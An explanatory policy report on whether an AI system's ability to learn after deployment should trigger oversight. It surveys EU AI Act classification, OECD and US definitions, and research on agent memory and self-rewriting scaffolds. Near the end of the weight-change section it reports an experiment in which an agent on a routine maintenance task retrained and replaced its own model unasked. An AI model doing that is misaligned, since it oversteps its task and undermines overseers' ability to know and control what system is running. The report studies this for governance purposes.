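# Whether learning ability is the right trigger for oversight of deployed AI

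## What does it mean for a property of an AI system to trigger oversight?

Laws on artificial intelligence put different duties on different systems. A spelling checker and a program that helps a hospital decide which patient a doctor sees first may both contain AI, but no legislature wants to treat them alike. Every such law therefore needs a trigger, which is a fact about a system, its maker or its use that makes a legal duty apply. One candidate is the ability to learn after release, because a system that keeps learning may drift away from the version that was checked. The main competing properties are autonomy, generality and capability. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law of this kind, relies mostly on the use that a maker intends instead.

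An oversight rule would have to sort systems like the following two. A recruitment firm uses a model to score each job application against the job description, and recruiters interview the highest-scoring applicants first. The model has not changed since the firm bought it. At another company, an office agent answers email, books travel, orders supplies and updates spreadsheets. Its model has not changed either, but the agent keeps notes on suppliers, staff and past mistakes, and reads them before each new task. After six months, it can handle tasks that it got wrong in its first week.

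### Inside the two systems

Both systems contain a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input (an application, an email) into an output (a score, a reply). Developers train the model before it is used, by running it on large amounts of data while a mathematical procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Most models on the market are frozen, meaning that their weights do not change while they are in use.

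The office agent differs from the applicant screener in its scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold gives the model instructions, connects it to tools such as a mail account or a supplier's website, and lets it try again when a first attempt fails. A model in a scaffold is an agent if it takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. The office agent's notes are its persistent memory, which is information it writes in one session and reads in later ones without any change to its weights.

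*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved considerably. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but an inspector who had visited only Anthropic's offices would have misjudged how the system behaves elsewhere.

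### Four properties that vary independently

| Property | Meaning | A system that has it and lacks the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Lasting change in a system's behaviour that comes from its experience in use, whether memory or weights hold the change | A phone keyboard that picks up its owner's slang. It only suggests words, and it can do little damage. |
| Autonomy | The degree to which a system acts without human involvement | A pool-cleaning robot with a fixed vision model. It works all night with nobody watching, and all it does is clean pools. |
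| Generality | The range of different tasks a system can perform competently | A small frozen chatbot on a laptop. It is passable at recipes, grammar and school history, replies only when someone types, and is too weak to help with anything dangerous. |
| Capability | What a system can do at its best, particularly in tasks that could cause serious harm | A frozen chemistry model that designs highly toxic molecules when a specialist asks for them, and does nothing else. |

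All four properties are matters of degree, and they tend to occur together in the most advanced agents. A law that used one as a proxy for the rest would still misclassify the unusual cases in the table.

The applicant screener has hardly any of the four properties. It is frozen and narrow, it does nothing until a recruiter loads a batch of applications, and it could not help anyone build a weapon. But it can still rank several thousand people at the bottom of a list because of a gap in their employment history. The office agent is highly autonomous and general. Whether it learns depends on whether its notes count as learning, and its capability depends largely on which model and tools its maker chose.

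### The three jobs of a trigger

A legislature can use a trigger to decide who owes any duty at all (scope), which systems covered by the law carry heavier duties (strictness), and when an earlier assessment has expired because it no longer describes the running system (re-checking).

A law can cover an AI system but include few requirements for re-checking it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines rules for the most advanced AI as they stood in January 2026, focusing on systems that companies use only in-house. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both covered such systems, although that coverage depended on the word "extensively", which neither statute defined. Developers had to summarise their internal use every quarter and review their safety frameworks once a year, but neither law defined which changes to a system required a new disclosure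 in between. Under the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, providers had to reassess a model when its capabilities changed materially, but Kwon and Casper point out that the providers themselves decided what was material.

Whether learning is a good trigger depends on what the trigger is for. If it decides which systems are overseen, learning would bring in the phone keyboard and, if notes do not count as learning, leave out both systems that a regulator might care about. Learning is much better suited to deciding when to re-check a system, because an assessor's report describes the system as it was on one day, and a system that learns changes after that. Intended use works better for deciding which systems are overseen than for deciding when to re-check them. It easily separates the screener from the keyboard, but the office agent's purpose is still "general office work"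 after several thousand notes, so a rule that waits for a change of purpose would never require re-checking it.

Re-checking can depend on whether something relevant has changed, whatever the cause, and not just on learning or purpose. Some organisations that use high-risk systems in the EU will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before deployment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they will also have to update that assessment if relevant elements change during use.

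### Intended use, the main rival

Apart from outright bans on certain practices, the AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's official online copy, sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

One way a system can be high-risk is under product safety law. The system must be a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, and that product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. Medical devices and lifts are examples. A conformity assessment checks that a product meets EU requirements, and for many products the maker may do it alone.

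The other route is a list of uses. The European Union's *Annex III* lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is covered only if its use is listed. Under employment, the list includes systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications", which describes the screener. A provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

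The European Commission's draft examples for hiring show how fine these distinctions are. A tool that ranks candidates for a recruiter is high-risk, even if the recruiter can overrule it. A tool that schedules the interviews is exempt. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the category altogether, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its advice. The same frozen model could be used in both the ranking tool and the CV tool.

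The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the class. Human involvement matters later, because high-risk systems must have human oversight, and because involving a human can help a provider show that a task is merely preparatory. Autonomy thus has almost no effect on which systems are classed as high-risk, though it considerably affects what their providers must then do. The guidelines are not binding and are still a draft. *Intentionality Unlocked*, a commentary from EPD, a network of democracy-support organisations, gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final text.

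The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives as one reason for the delay that the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies had published only one of them by that month. A system already on the market when the duties begin will be subject to them only if its design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their designs stay the same.

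The same amending law gives learning a small role. Its list of codes for outside assessment bodies includes one for systems that "learn from their environment", so a body's authorisation can specify whether it may assess such systems. The phrase may well refer to how developers train a system rather than to learning after release. Either way, the code helps determine which bodies are competent to assess a system and puts no extra duty on the system's maker.

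The office agent is harder to classify than the screener. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The classification depends largely on how the provider markets the agent. If a provider presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the agent would be high-risk. Forbidding CV screening in the terms of service would not help a provider that advertises the agent for that use. Splitting the work among several agents would not help either, because the draft guidelines treat linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

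The Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and these duties don't depend on intended use. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Act regulates these models by their capabilities.

### Five tests for a trigger

Five questions make it possible to compare learning, autonomy, generality, capability and intended use on the same terms.

1. Does the property track harm? Systems that have it should be likelier to hurt people than systems that lack it, and the worst cases should not slip through. Intended use passes for the screener, since losing a job to a faulty score is just the harm that the employment entry addresses. It does less well where harm arises outside any listed use. Running a vending machine is not among the eight areas, and nor is most of what an office agent does all day.

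2. Can anyone observe it before harm occurs? A provider must classify its system before putting it on the market, and the evidence (manuals, sales material, technical files) exists by then. A property that shows itself only after months of use would fail this test as a condition of entry, though it might still serve for re-checking.

3. Is it hard to evade? A company should not be able to escape a duty by rewording a document or rearranging its software while the risk stays the same. Intended use is weak here, because the provider writes the description that decides its own class. The Commission's draft rules on loose marketing and split systems are attempts to repair that weakness, and they will work only as well as the authorities who compare the brochure with the product.

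4. Does it stay valid over time? This covers both the rule and the individual system. A list of uses can age, which is why the Commission has to review Annex III every year and may propose additions. A verdict on one system can age as well. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that agents strain it.

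5. Does it point to someone able to act? A duty is of little use if it lands on a person who cannot see or change the thing that causes the risk. The Act starts with the provider, which is sensible for the screener. Suppose, though, that the office agent's maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses and a customer sets it to sorting CVs anyway. The customer has changed the intended purpose, so under the European Commission's reading it may take on the provider's duties. Normally the original maker would then have to hand over documentation and give technical access, but the Act lifts that obligation where the maker had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, an exemption that the European Union kept in its 2026 amendments. The customer could be left answering for a model whose weights it has never seen.

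## How does a deployed system change when its weights are frozen?

A model's input can change even when its weights are frozen. In an agent, the scaffold supplies much of that input, including standing instructions, the conversation so far, web pages and notes from earlier sessions. If any of that text changes, the same weights will produce different behaviour. This is how the office agent can get better at its job for six months without anyone retraining its model.

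### Levels of continual learning

One way to sort deployed systems is by where they keep the effects of experience. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes frozen systems from systems that learn at one or more of three levels.

A frozen system keeps nothing from one query to the next, so the applicant screener's score for its 500th CV does not depend on the previous 499.

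In-context learning lasts for one session, a stretch of interaction in which the model can still read what came before. If an employee tells the office agent that "Sam" is Samira in accounts and not Samuel in sales, the agent will get the name right for the rest of the session, because the correction stays in the text the model reads before each reply. When the session ends, the correction disappears. Chatbots and agents commonly learn in this weak sense.

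Storage-based learning uses persistent memory kept outside the model. Examples include the office agent's notes, the memory features of commercial chatbots, and the scripts that some agents save for reuse.

In parameter-based learning, experience changes the system's own parameters. These are usually the weights, but Pacchiardi and colleagues also count how a system's models are connected, and they place agents that rewrite their own architecture at this level. An agent could therefore reach this level while its weights stay frozen.

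A system may learn at several levels at once, either separately for each customer or from experience pooled across customers. The scheme excludes new versions that a developer releases and one-off retraining that a user orders, because neither is a continuous, automatic response to experience.

The office agent's model is frozen, but the system as a whole is not, because it carries notes from one session into the next. Its maker could truthfully advertise that the model never changes, even though the product changes every day.

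### State, input and output

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all of these systems with the same small piece of mathematics. Call the input *x* and the output *y*. The third ingredient is the internal state, *z*, which covers everything inside the system that can carry traces of the past: earlier messages, stored notes, even the weights. The system draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on both the state and the input:

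*p*(*y* | *z*, *x*)

This means "the probability of output *y*, given state *z* and input *x*". After each turn, an update rule *U* works out a new state from the old state, the input, the output and any feedback *r*, such as an error message or a complaint:

*z*(new) = *U*(*z*, *x*, *y*, *r*)

In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, so only the input matters. Its answers may still vary because models generate text partly at random, but the odds of each answer to a given input don't change over time. With in-context learning, the state grows during a session and then resets. Storage-based learning keeps part of the new state after the session, and parameter-based learning keeps changes to the weights or the connections between models.

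Copies of the same product therefore become different over time. Two firms that buy the office agent on the same day start with the same *z*, but after a few months of different suppliers and complaints, their copies may answer the same question differently. An agent's own outputs also partly determine what it experiences next, because it decides which website to open or whom to email. A test on the first day is a poor guide to how any one copy will later behave, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how behaviour develops over time.

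### A failed order and a note

Suppose a manager asks the office agent to order forty boxes of paper from a wholesaler. The agent has never used this wholesaler, so its memory store contains nothing relevant. The website rejects the order three times, and the agent gives up. An accounts clerk then explains that the wholesaler accepts orders above €500 only with a cost-centre code in the reference field.

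At the end of the session, the scaffold prompts the model to write one lesson. The model writes: "WHEN an order from this wholesaler exceeds €500, THEN enter code 4410 in the reference field before checkout." It also saves a short script that fills in the form. In the notation above, the request was *x*, the clerk's explanation was part of *r*, and the update rule has turned the old state into a new one containing the note and the script.

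A week later the manager makes the same request. The session is new, and the model has no record of the earlier conversation. But the scaffold searches the store for the wholesaler's name, finds the note and places it next to the request. The model reads both, runs the script, and the order goes through. The weights and the input *x* were identical on the two days, so the success is entirely due to the change in *z*.

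Some researchers would not call this learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and excludes memory and document retrieval, mainly because someone can delete a document that contains harmful information, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently when something has gone wrong. It is a weaker reason when deciding whether an old test result still holds, because the agent can now order the paper, which it could not do when it passed the test.

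Another objection is that people may be too quick to see learning in an agent that has merely changed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can store more, or score better on one task, without any lasting change in its later behaviour. To count as continual learning, a gain should survive delay and interference from other tasks, remain open to revision when the world changes, and transfer to situations the agent has not met. The paper order passes only part of this test. The note survived for a week, but it may be useless with any other wholesaler, and nobody knows what the agent will do when this one drops its €500 rule.

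### Changes that are not learning

Plenty of other events can alter what the office agent does, and most of them have nothing to do with its experience.

| What happens to the office agent | Do its weights change? | Does its own experience cause the change? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee corrects a name, and the agent gets it right until the session ends | No | Yes, briefly |
| It saves a note or a script and uses it the following week | No | Yes |
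| Its maker connects it to the firm's bank account | No | No |
| A manager lets it place orders without approval | No | No |
| Its maker pays for ten attempts at each task instead of one | No | No |
| Its maker rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads in every session | No | Only if the maker draws on the agent's records |
| Its maker swaps in a newer model | Yes | Usually not |
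| Its model retrains every night on the day's corrections | Yes | Yes |

The bank connection could easily matter more than several thousand notes.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements in ability that do not come from a better base model, and describes three sources of them. Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

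Inference gain comes from using more computation on each task, for example by letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts. Goemans and colleagues report that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks. It did so by using roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Using more computation in this way narrows the gap between the best models and those just behind them, which is a problem for laws that use training compute as a proxy for capability.

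A system with frozen weights can gain capabilities from tools, prompts and scaffolds. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent built on a language model to discover a "zero-day", a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most systems companies build on top of leading models do not extend what AI can do in this way. But the exceptions are often cheap to build, and once somebody publishes the design of a good scaffold, anyone can copy it.

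Asset gain comes from something the model's developer never had, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's specialised hardware. Its size is hard to estimate because few people can test it. The best-known early estimate of gains without expensive retraining is by Davidson and colleagues in 2023. According to Goemans and colleagues, they estimated that specialised data sets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute, the computation used in the first and largest phase of training. That figure is for specialised data, so it doesn't indicate how much notes or scaffolds add.

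The taxonomy does not cleanly separate changes that alter the weights from changes that leave them frozen. Systems gain includes fine-tuning for a narrow use, which changes the weights. Permissions have no obvious place in the taxonomy, because letting an agent spend money without asking does not make it more skilled, although it can then do much more damage. Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning as a largely future development because they think it typically requires changing parameters. They would probably class the office agent's notes as systems gain. Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing within weeks of them, class such notes as storage-based learning, so the two groups disagree about whether the same agent learns.

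### What memory adds

An experiment on a simulated bank closely resembles the paper order. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent 97 customer-service tasks and about 700 policy documents to search. A second model played the customer, and in nearly every task the agent succeeded only if the bank's database ended up exactly right. The agent attempted the full set of tasks four times. In the control version, it remembered nothing between rounds. In a second version, it was told after each task whether it had succeeded and could write down a lesson. In a third, it was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure and could turn that into a WHEN–THEN rule.

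With Mistral Large as the model, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as the control when it received only verdicts, and 2.6 times as often when it received corrections. Corrections also let it solve, at least once, 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. The best published models had reached only about 40% on this benchmark, even when testers put the crucial documents directly into the prompt.

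The gains are large, but the test design favoured memory. Later rounds repeated the tasks from the first, and corrections contained the full answer, so some of the improvement is closer to remembering a solution than to acquiring a skill. The feedback was also always right, while customer feedback is not. Employees of the company that makes the memory system wrote the paper.

The transfer result may be the most interesting one for oversight. Tablan and colleagues froze the two stores of rules and let each model read the store the other had built. Mistral's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than with no memory, and Sonnet's was about 7 points higher. So replacing the model in an agent does not necessarily erase what the agent has learned, and a company could give one agent's experience to another that has never done the job.

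*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that received tasks one at a time, with no outside feedback on whether it had succeeded. After each attempt, a language model judged the result, and the agent saved general strategies from its successes and warnings from its failures in memory. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points.

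Those gains are smaller than the bank's, but they are arguably better evidence of learning, because the agent was not repeating tasks whose answers it had already seen. They also did not depend on a very accurate judge. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, and the agent did about equally well with simulated judges whose accuracies ranged from 70% to 90%.

Ouyang and colleagues then combined memory with extra computation. On the shopping tasks, making five attempts and keeping the best one raised the agent's success rate from 39.0% to 42.2% without memory and from 49.7% to 55.1% with it. The extra attempts helped more when the agent had memory, so an assessor who measured each change on its own would underestimate their combined effect.

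An agent can also edit its own instructions. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that kept a "playbook" of short entries, each with a count of how often it had helped or misled the model. One copy of the model attempted a task, another drew lessons from the attempt, and a third proposed small additions to the playbook. With DeepSeek-V3.1's weights frozen and no answer key, the average score on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps such as email, rose from 42.4% to 59.5%. About three points of that gain came from letting the agent practise on separate training tasks first.

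The same method failed where the agent could not reliably tell whether it had done well. On FiNER, where a model labels items in financial documents, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the agent could see the right answers while working, but fell to 67.3% when it could not. An agent gets useful feedback when its code crashes, but not when it mislabels an item in a financial document.

### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

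Some agents go beyond keeping notes and change the software around the model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhang and a different Hu) started with a simple coding agent that could only run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked an agent from its archive. That agent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The program then tested the modified agent on coding and added it to the archive if it worked and could still edit code.

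The underlying models stayed frozen, but the agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways of managing long inputs, and a procedure for reviewing their own work. Scores rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the starting agent was deliberately simple, so the size of the gains is mainly of historical interest.

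Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with more recent models in *Self-Harness*. They had a fixed model improve its own scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. The evaluation software grouped the agent's failures by cause, the model proposed small edits aimed at particular causes, and the software tested each edit before accepting it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, all three models improved on held-out tasks, whose logs the model never saw. MiniMax M2.5 went from 40.5% to 61.9%, Qwen3.5 from 23.8% to 38.1%, and GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%.

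The edits were mundane. One made MiniMax create the required output files earlier, and another stopped it from repeating a series of tool calls that wasn't working. Each model needed different fixes, which suggests that a poor scaffold hides much of the ability a model already has.

The held-out scores are probably slightly inflated, because the software rejected any edit that lowered them, so the held-out tasks helped select the scaffold they were supposed to test. The starting scaffold was again minimal, and a product that engineers have tuned for a year would presumably have less room to improve. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of this research, adds that unrestricted rewrites aimed at a single score easily break other parts of the system and overfit to the development tasks.

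Both experiments also relied on automatic marking. The office agent has no marker for most of its work, and an agent that rewrites its scaffold based on a few polite emails could go badly wrong.

### Where memory fails

Experiments by people who have built a memory system tend to show that it works, but a broader comparison is less encouraging. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested several models and memory designs in six fields, including sales forecasting, poker and disease outbreak analysis. Each field had a hidden pattern that an agent could discover only through experience, such as an opponent's habits or a database's odd naming conventions.

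The researchers ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement experience had delivered:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 with a fresh start and 55 with experience, its gain is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The best system, which gained 25.4%, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory, only the full record of what had happened so far.

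Elaborate memory systems did not generally do better than simple ones. The playbook method, which had worked well on AppWorld, came tenth of twelve systems with a gain of 8.6%, and it was the most expensive to run. With the same model, GPT-5.4, keeping the full record produced a gain of 20.1% at less than a third of the cost. Mem0, a commercial memory tool, roughly matched the full record but did not beat it.

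Results varied at least as much between tasks as between systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, achieved 65.1% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting and 43.6% in querying the database. The top-ranked system learned almost nothing from the outbreak studies, the codebase or the poker. Halfway through the database task, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, which made some earlier lessons false. Asawa and colleagues found that leading systems often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. None of the systems changed its weights, so the benchmark did not test whether parameter-based learning would do better.

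Memory can also destroy abilities that an agent already had. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this most clearly. Without memory, GPT-5.4 could solve a set of 19 visual puzzles every time. The model was then shown the same puzzles one by one, with the correct solutions, and revised its written lessons after each. After ten rounds of this, it could solve only about 53% of them. Bad examples cannot explain the decline, because the lessons came from correct answers to the same puzzles. When the model instead drew its lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, its score stayed at 100%.

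Repeated rewriting seems to be the cause. Each revision loses some detail, and the next one builds on what is left. The office agent's note might first shrink to "this wholesaler needs a code" and then to "always enter 4410", which would cause errors in everyone else's orders.

More capable agents still run into the problem, but later. Zhang and colleagues also gave four recent models full control over their own memory, including the ability to delete entries, and tracked their accuracy over 400 steps.

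| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four agents improved and then declined, and two ended up worse than they would have been without a memory. Only Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain. Someone who tested one of these agents near its peak would have approved a system that was about to get worse without any update from the developer. In other experiments by the same team, keeping the raw records of past tasks avoided much of the damage. But the records accumulate, and an agent that runs for years will have to summarise them.

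*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory and failed with it. In 52% of those failures, the agent had followed an item in its memory, and most often the item was wrong. The proposed remedy links every lesson to the record of the task it came from, so the agent can check it. That reduced the rate at which memory made the agent fail tasks it could otherwise solve from 6.5% to 4.5%, and the agent still did 10.7 points better on average than one without memory. A system can evidently improve overall while getting worse at some tasks it used to do reliably.

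Errors in memory may also lead to more errors. A stored rule influences what an agent does, and the agent derives new rules from the record of what it did, so a mistake in one rule can carry over into later ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this pattern. If the pattern is common, the claim that a bad memory is easy to delete becomes less convincing, because deleting the original note about code 4410 would not remove the three rules that the agent had since derived from it.

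### Deployed weights that do change

The weights of a deployed model are not always frozen. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, several times a day, according to Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. Updates that frequent are hard to distinguish from parameter-based learning. If each new version is trained on the suggestions that users accepted or rejected a few hours earlier, their responses are changing the weights, even though the changes go through a company's release process. An assessor's test of the model could be a version or two out of date within hours.

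General-purpose models differed, at least until recently. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI laboratory had released one that could update itself through everyday use. In spring 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues described memory features as already in wide use and changes to weights after deployment as still under research. That June, Goemans and colleagues called the current generation of language models largely static. By then, the major laboratories had added storage-based learning to their products, so both ChatGPT and Claude could carry information from one session to another.

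One obstacle to retraining is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a model to lose old abilities as it trains on new material. It can also lose its safety training, which is stored in the same weights. Another obstacle is the cost of training infrastructure and of the "fresh evaluation and safety cycle" that Tablan and colleagues say every change of weights requires. They present memory as a way to avoid these costs. That makes commercial sense, but the bank agent's behaviour changed a great deal without any such evaluation.

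Developers do release new versions. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a company usually collects feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it and only then deploys it, so no model learns while it serves users. Outsiders often cannot tell how frequently this happens. An update can also disrupt the rest of the system because new weights fail in new ways, and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* warns that this makes older checks in the scaffold obsolete.

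Agents as well as developers can change a system's weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which an agent with a routine software-maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered it, although nobody had told it to.

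## What do EU, OECD and US definitions of AI say about learning?

None of the main definitions of AI requires a system to learn after its release, though several contain the word "learning" or something close to it. A legislature worried about systems that change after release could add that requirement to its own definition. Frozen models would then count as ordinary software, and the law would apply only to products such as a model that retrains every night.

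"Learning" also has two meanings in these texts. Nearly every modern model learned during development, when its makers adjusted its weights using training data. Far fewer systems keep learning after release from the people and situations they encounter. The applicant screener, for example, has learned nothing since development. Drafters often use the same word for both, so a reader can easily mistake a clause about how engineers build AI for one about how AI changes after release.

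### The OECD adds adaptiveness

Much of the current wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Its recommendations are not binding, but legislators copy them. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) compares the successive versions of the OECD definition. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans define. It mentioned "varying levels of autonomy" but did not mention learning.

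OECD member countries approved a revision of the definition in November 2023. The revision allowed objectives to be "explicit or implicit", added "content" to the list of outputs to clearly cover generative AI, and ended with a new sentence stating that AI systems differ in their "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD explained that some systems keep evolving during use, such as recommender systems that adapt to a person's tastes and voice recognition that adapts to a person's voice. It described adaptiveness as "an additional characterisation of an important group of AI systems", rather than as a requirement.

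In the same sentence, the OECD also reworded the old phrase "operate with varying levels" because it could suggest that a single system's autonomy might rise or fall over time. The definition therefore covers differences in autonomy between systems but not changes within one system. Yet an office agent's autonomy does rise over time if its notes accumulate and its manager keeps widening its permissions.

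In a March 2024 explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) linked adaptiveness mainly to machine-learning systems that keep evolving after their initial development. But it also said that these systems change their behaviour through contact with data before or after deployment, and that developers may train a system once, periodically or continually. This again blurs the distinction between learning before and after deployment, because a model that was trained during development and then frozen has changed through contact with data but is not adaptive "after deployment" in any ordinary sense.

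### The EU makes learning in use optional

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act takes most of its wording from the OECD's. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), autonomy entered these definitions first and adaptiveness later added a dimension of time. Under the Act, an AI system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" but only "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use", so the EU drafters, at least, clearly meant learning in use.

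Under the EU definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, formally adopted in July 2025, split the definition into seven elements. Autonomy is necessary (paragraph 20), but self-learning is "facultative", meaning optional (paragraph 23), so a system that never changes after release can still be AI.

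The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate manually throughout. Software that works out its output by itself qualifies, even if someone has to type in every input. The applicant screener therefore meets the requirement, although it does nothing until a recruiter loads a batch of applications. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, points out that conventional software can also meet the requirement if autonomy just means automation.

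Inference therefore separates AI from other software. The European Commission interprets inference broadly, as covering both how a finished system produces outputs and how its developers derived a model from data. There are two main ways to meet the requirement. One is machine learning during development. The other is to encode human knowledge as facts and rules and have the software reason from them, as early expert systems for medical diagnosis did. A system may also learn while in use, but the EU definition does not require it.

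### Two American definitions

The first federal definition, section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for the 2019 financial year, is a list. Congress wrote it partly to help the Department of Defense coordinate and fund its work on AI. The term "includes" five kinds of thing, and fitting any one of them is enough:

1. a system that works in changing, unpredictable conditions with little human supervision, or one that can "learn from experience" and do better as it receives data
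2. a system that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities, such as perception, planning, learning or communication
3. a system whose designers meant it to think or act like a human
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
5. a system whose designers meant it to act rationally, such as a software agent that pursues goals by planning, learning and acting

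Some form of the word "learn" appears in four of the five. Learning is an ability of the system in the first, something the task requires in the second, part of the name of a technique in the fourth, and a means of reaching goals in the fifth. Only the first could cover a system solely because it learns from experience, and it does not specify whether that experience comes before or after release. This leaves unclear whether a frozen chatbot, which could learn during training but cannot now, meets that test. The chatbot qualifies anyway because it communicates and its makers used machine learning.

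The second definition, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), appears in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), a chapter that Congress enacted in January 2021. It closely follows the OECD's 2019 wording and has no reference to learning or autonomy. It adds that AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to form options. Turning perceptions into models could well describe training, but the definition does not specify when this happens. The same chapter defines machine learning separately, as an application of AI.

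Nathan Walker, a contributor to the handbook by Adams and colleagues, considers the omission a serious gap because systems that change after deployment can drift or amplify bias. He wants Congress to add to the definition generated content and both autonomy and adaptivity after deployment. These changes would make the definition more accurate but cover few additional systems.

The US federal government is inconsistent about which definition it uses. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on how agencies should use AI cites the definition in section 238(g), which Walker considers a mistake. But Presidents Biden and Trump used the 2021 definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. An agency could have to follow both a memorandum that treats learning from experience as one sufficient condition for being AI and an executive order whose definition doesn't mention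 learning.

### The UK's adaptivity

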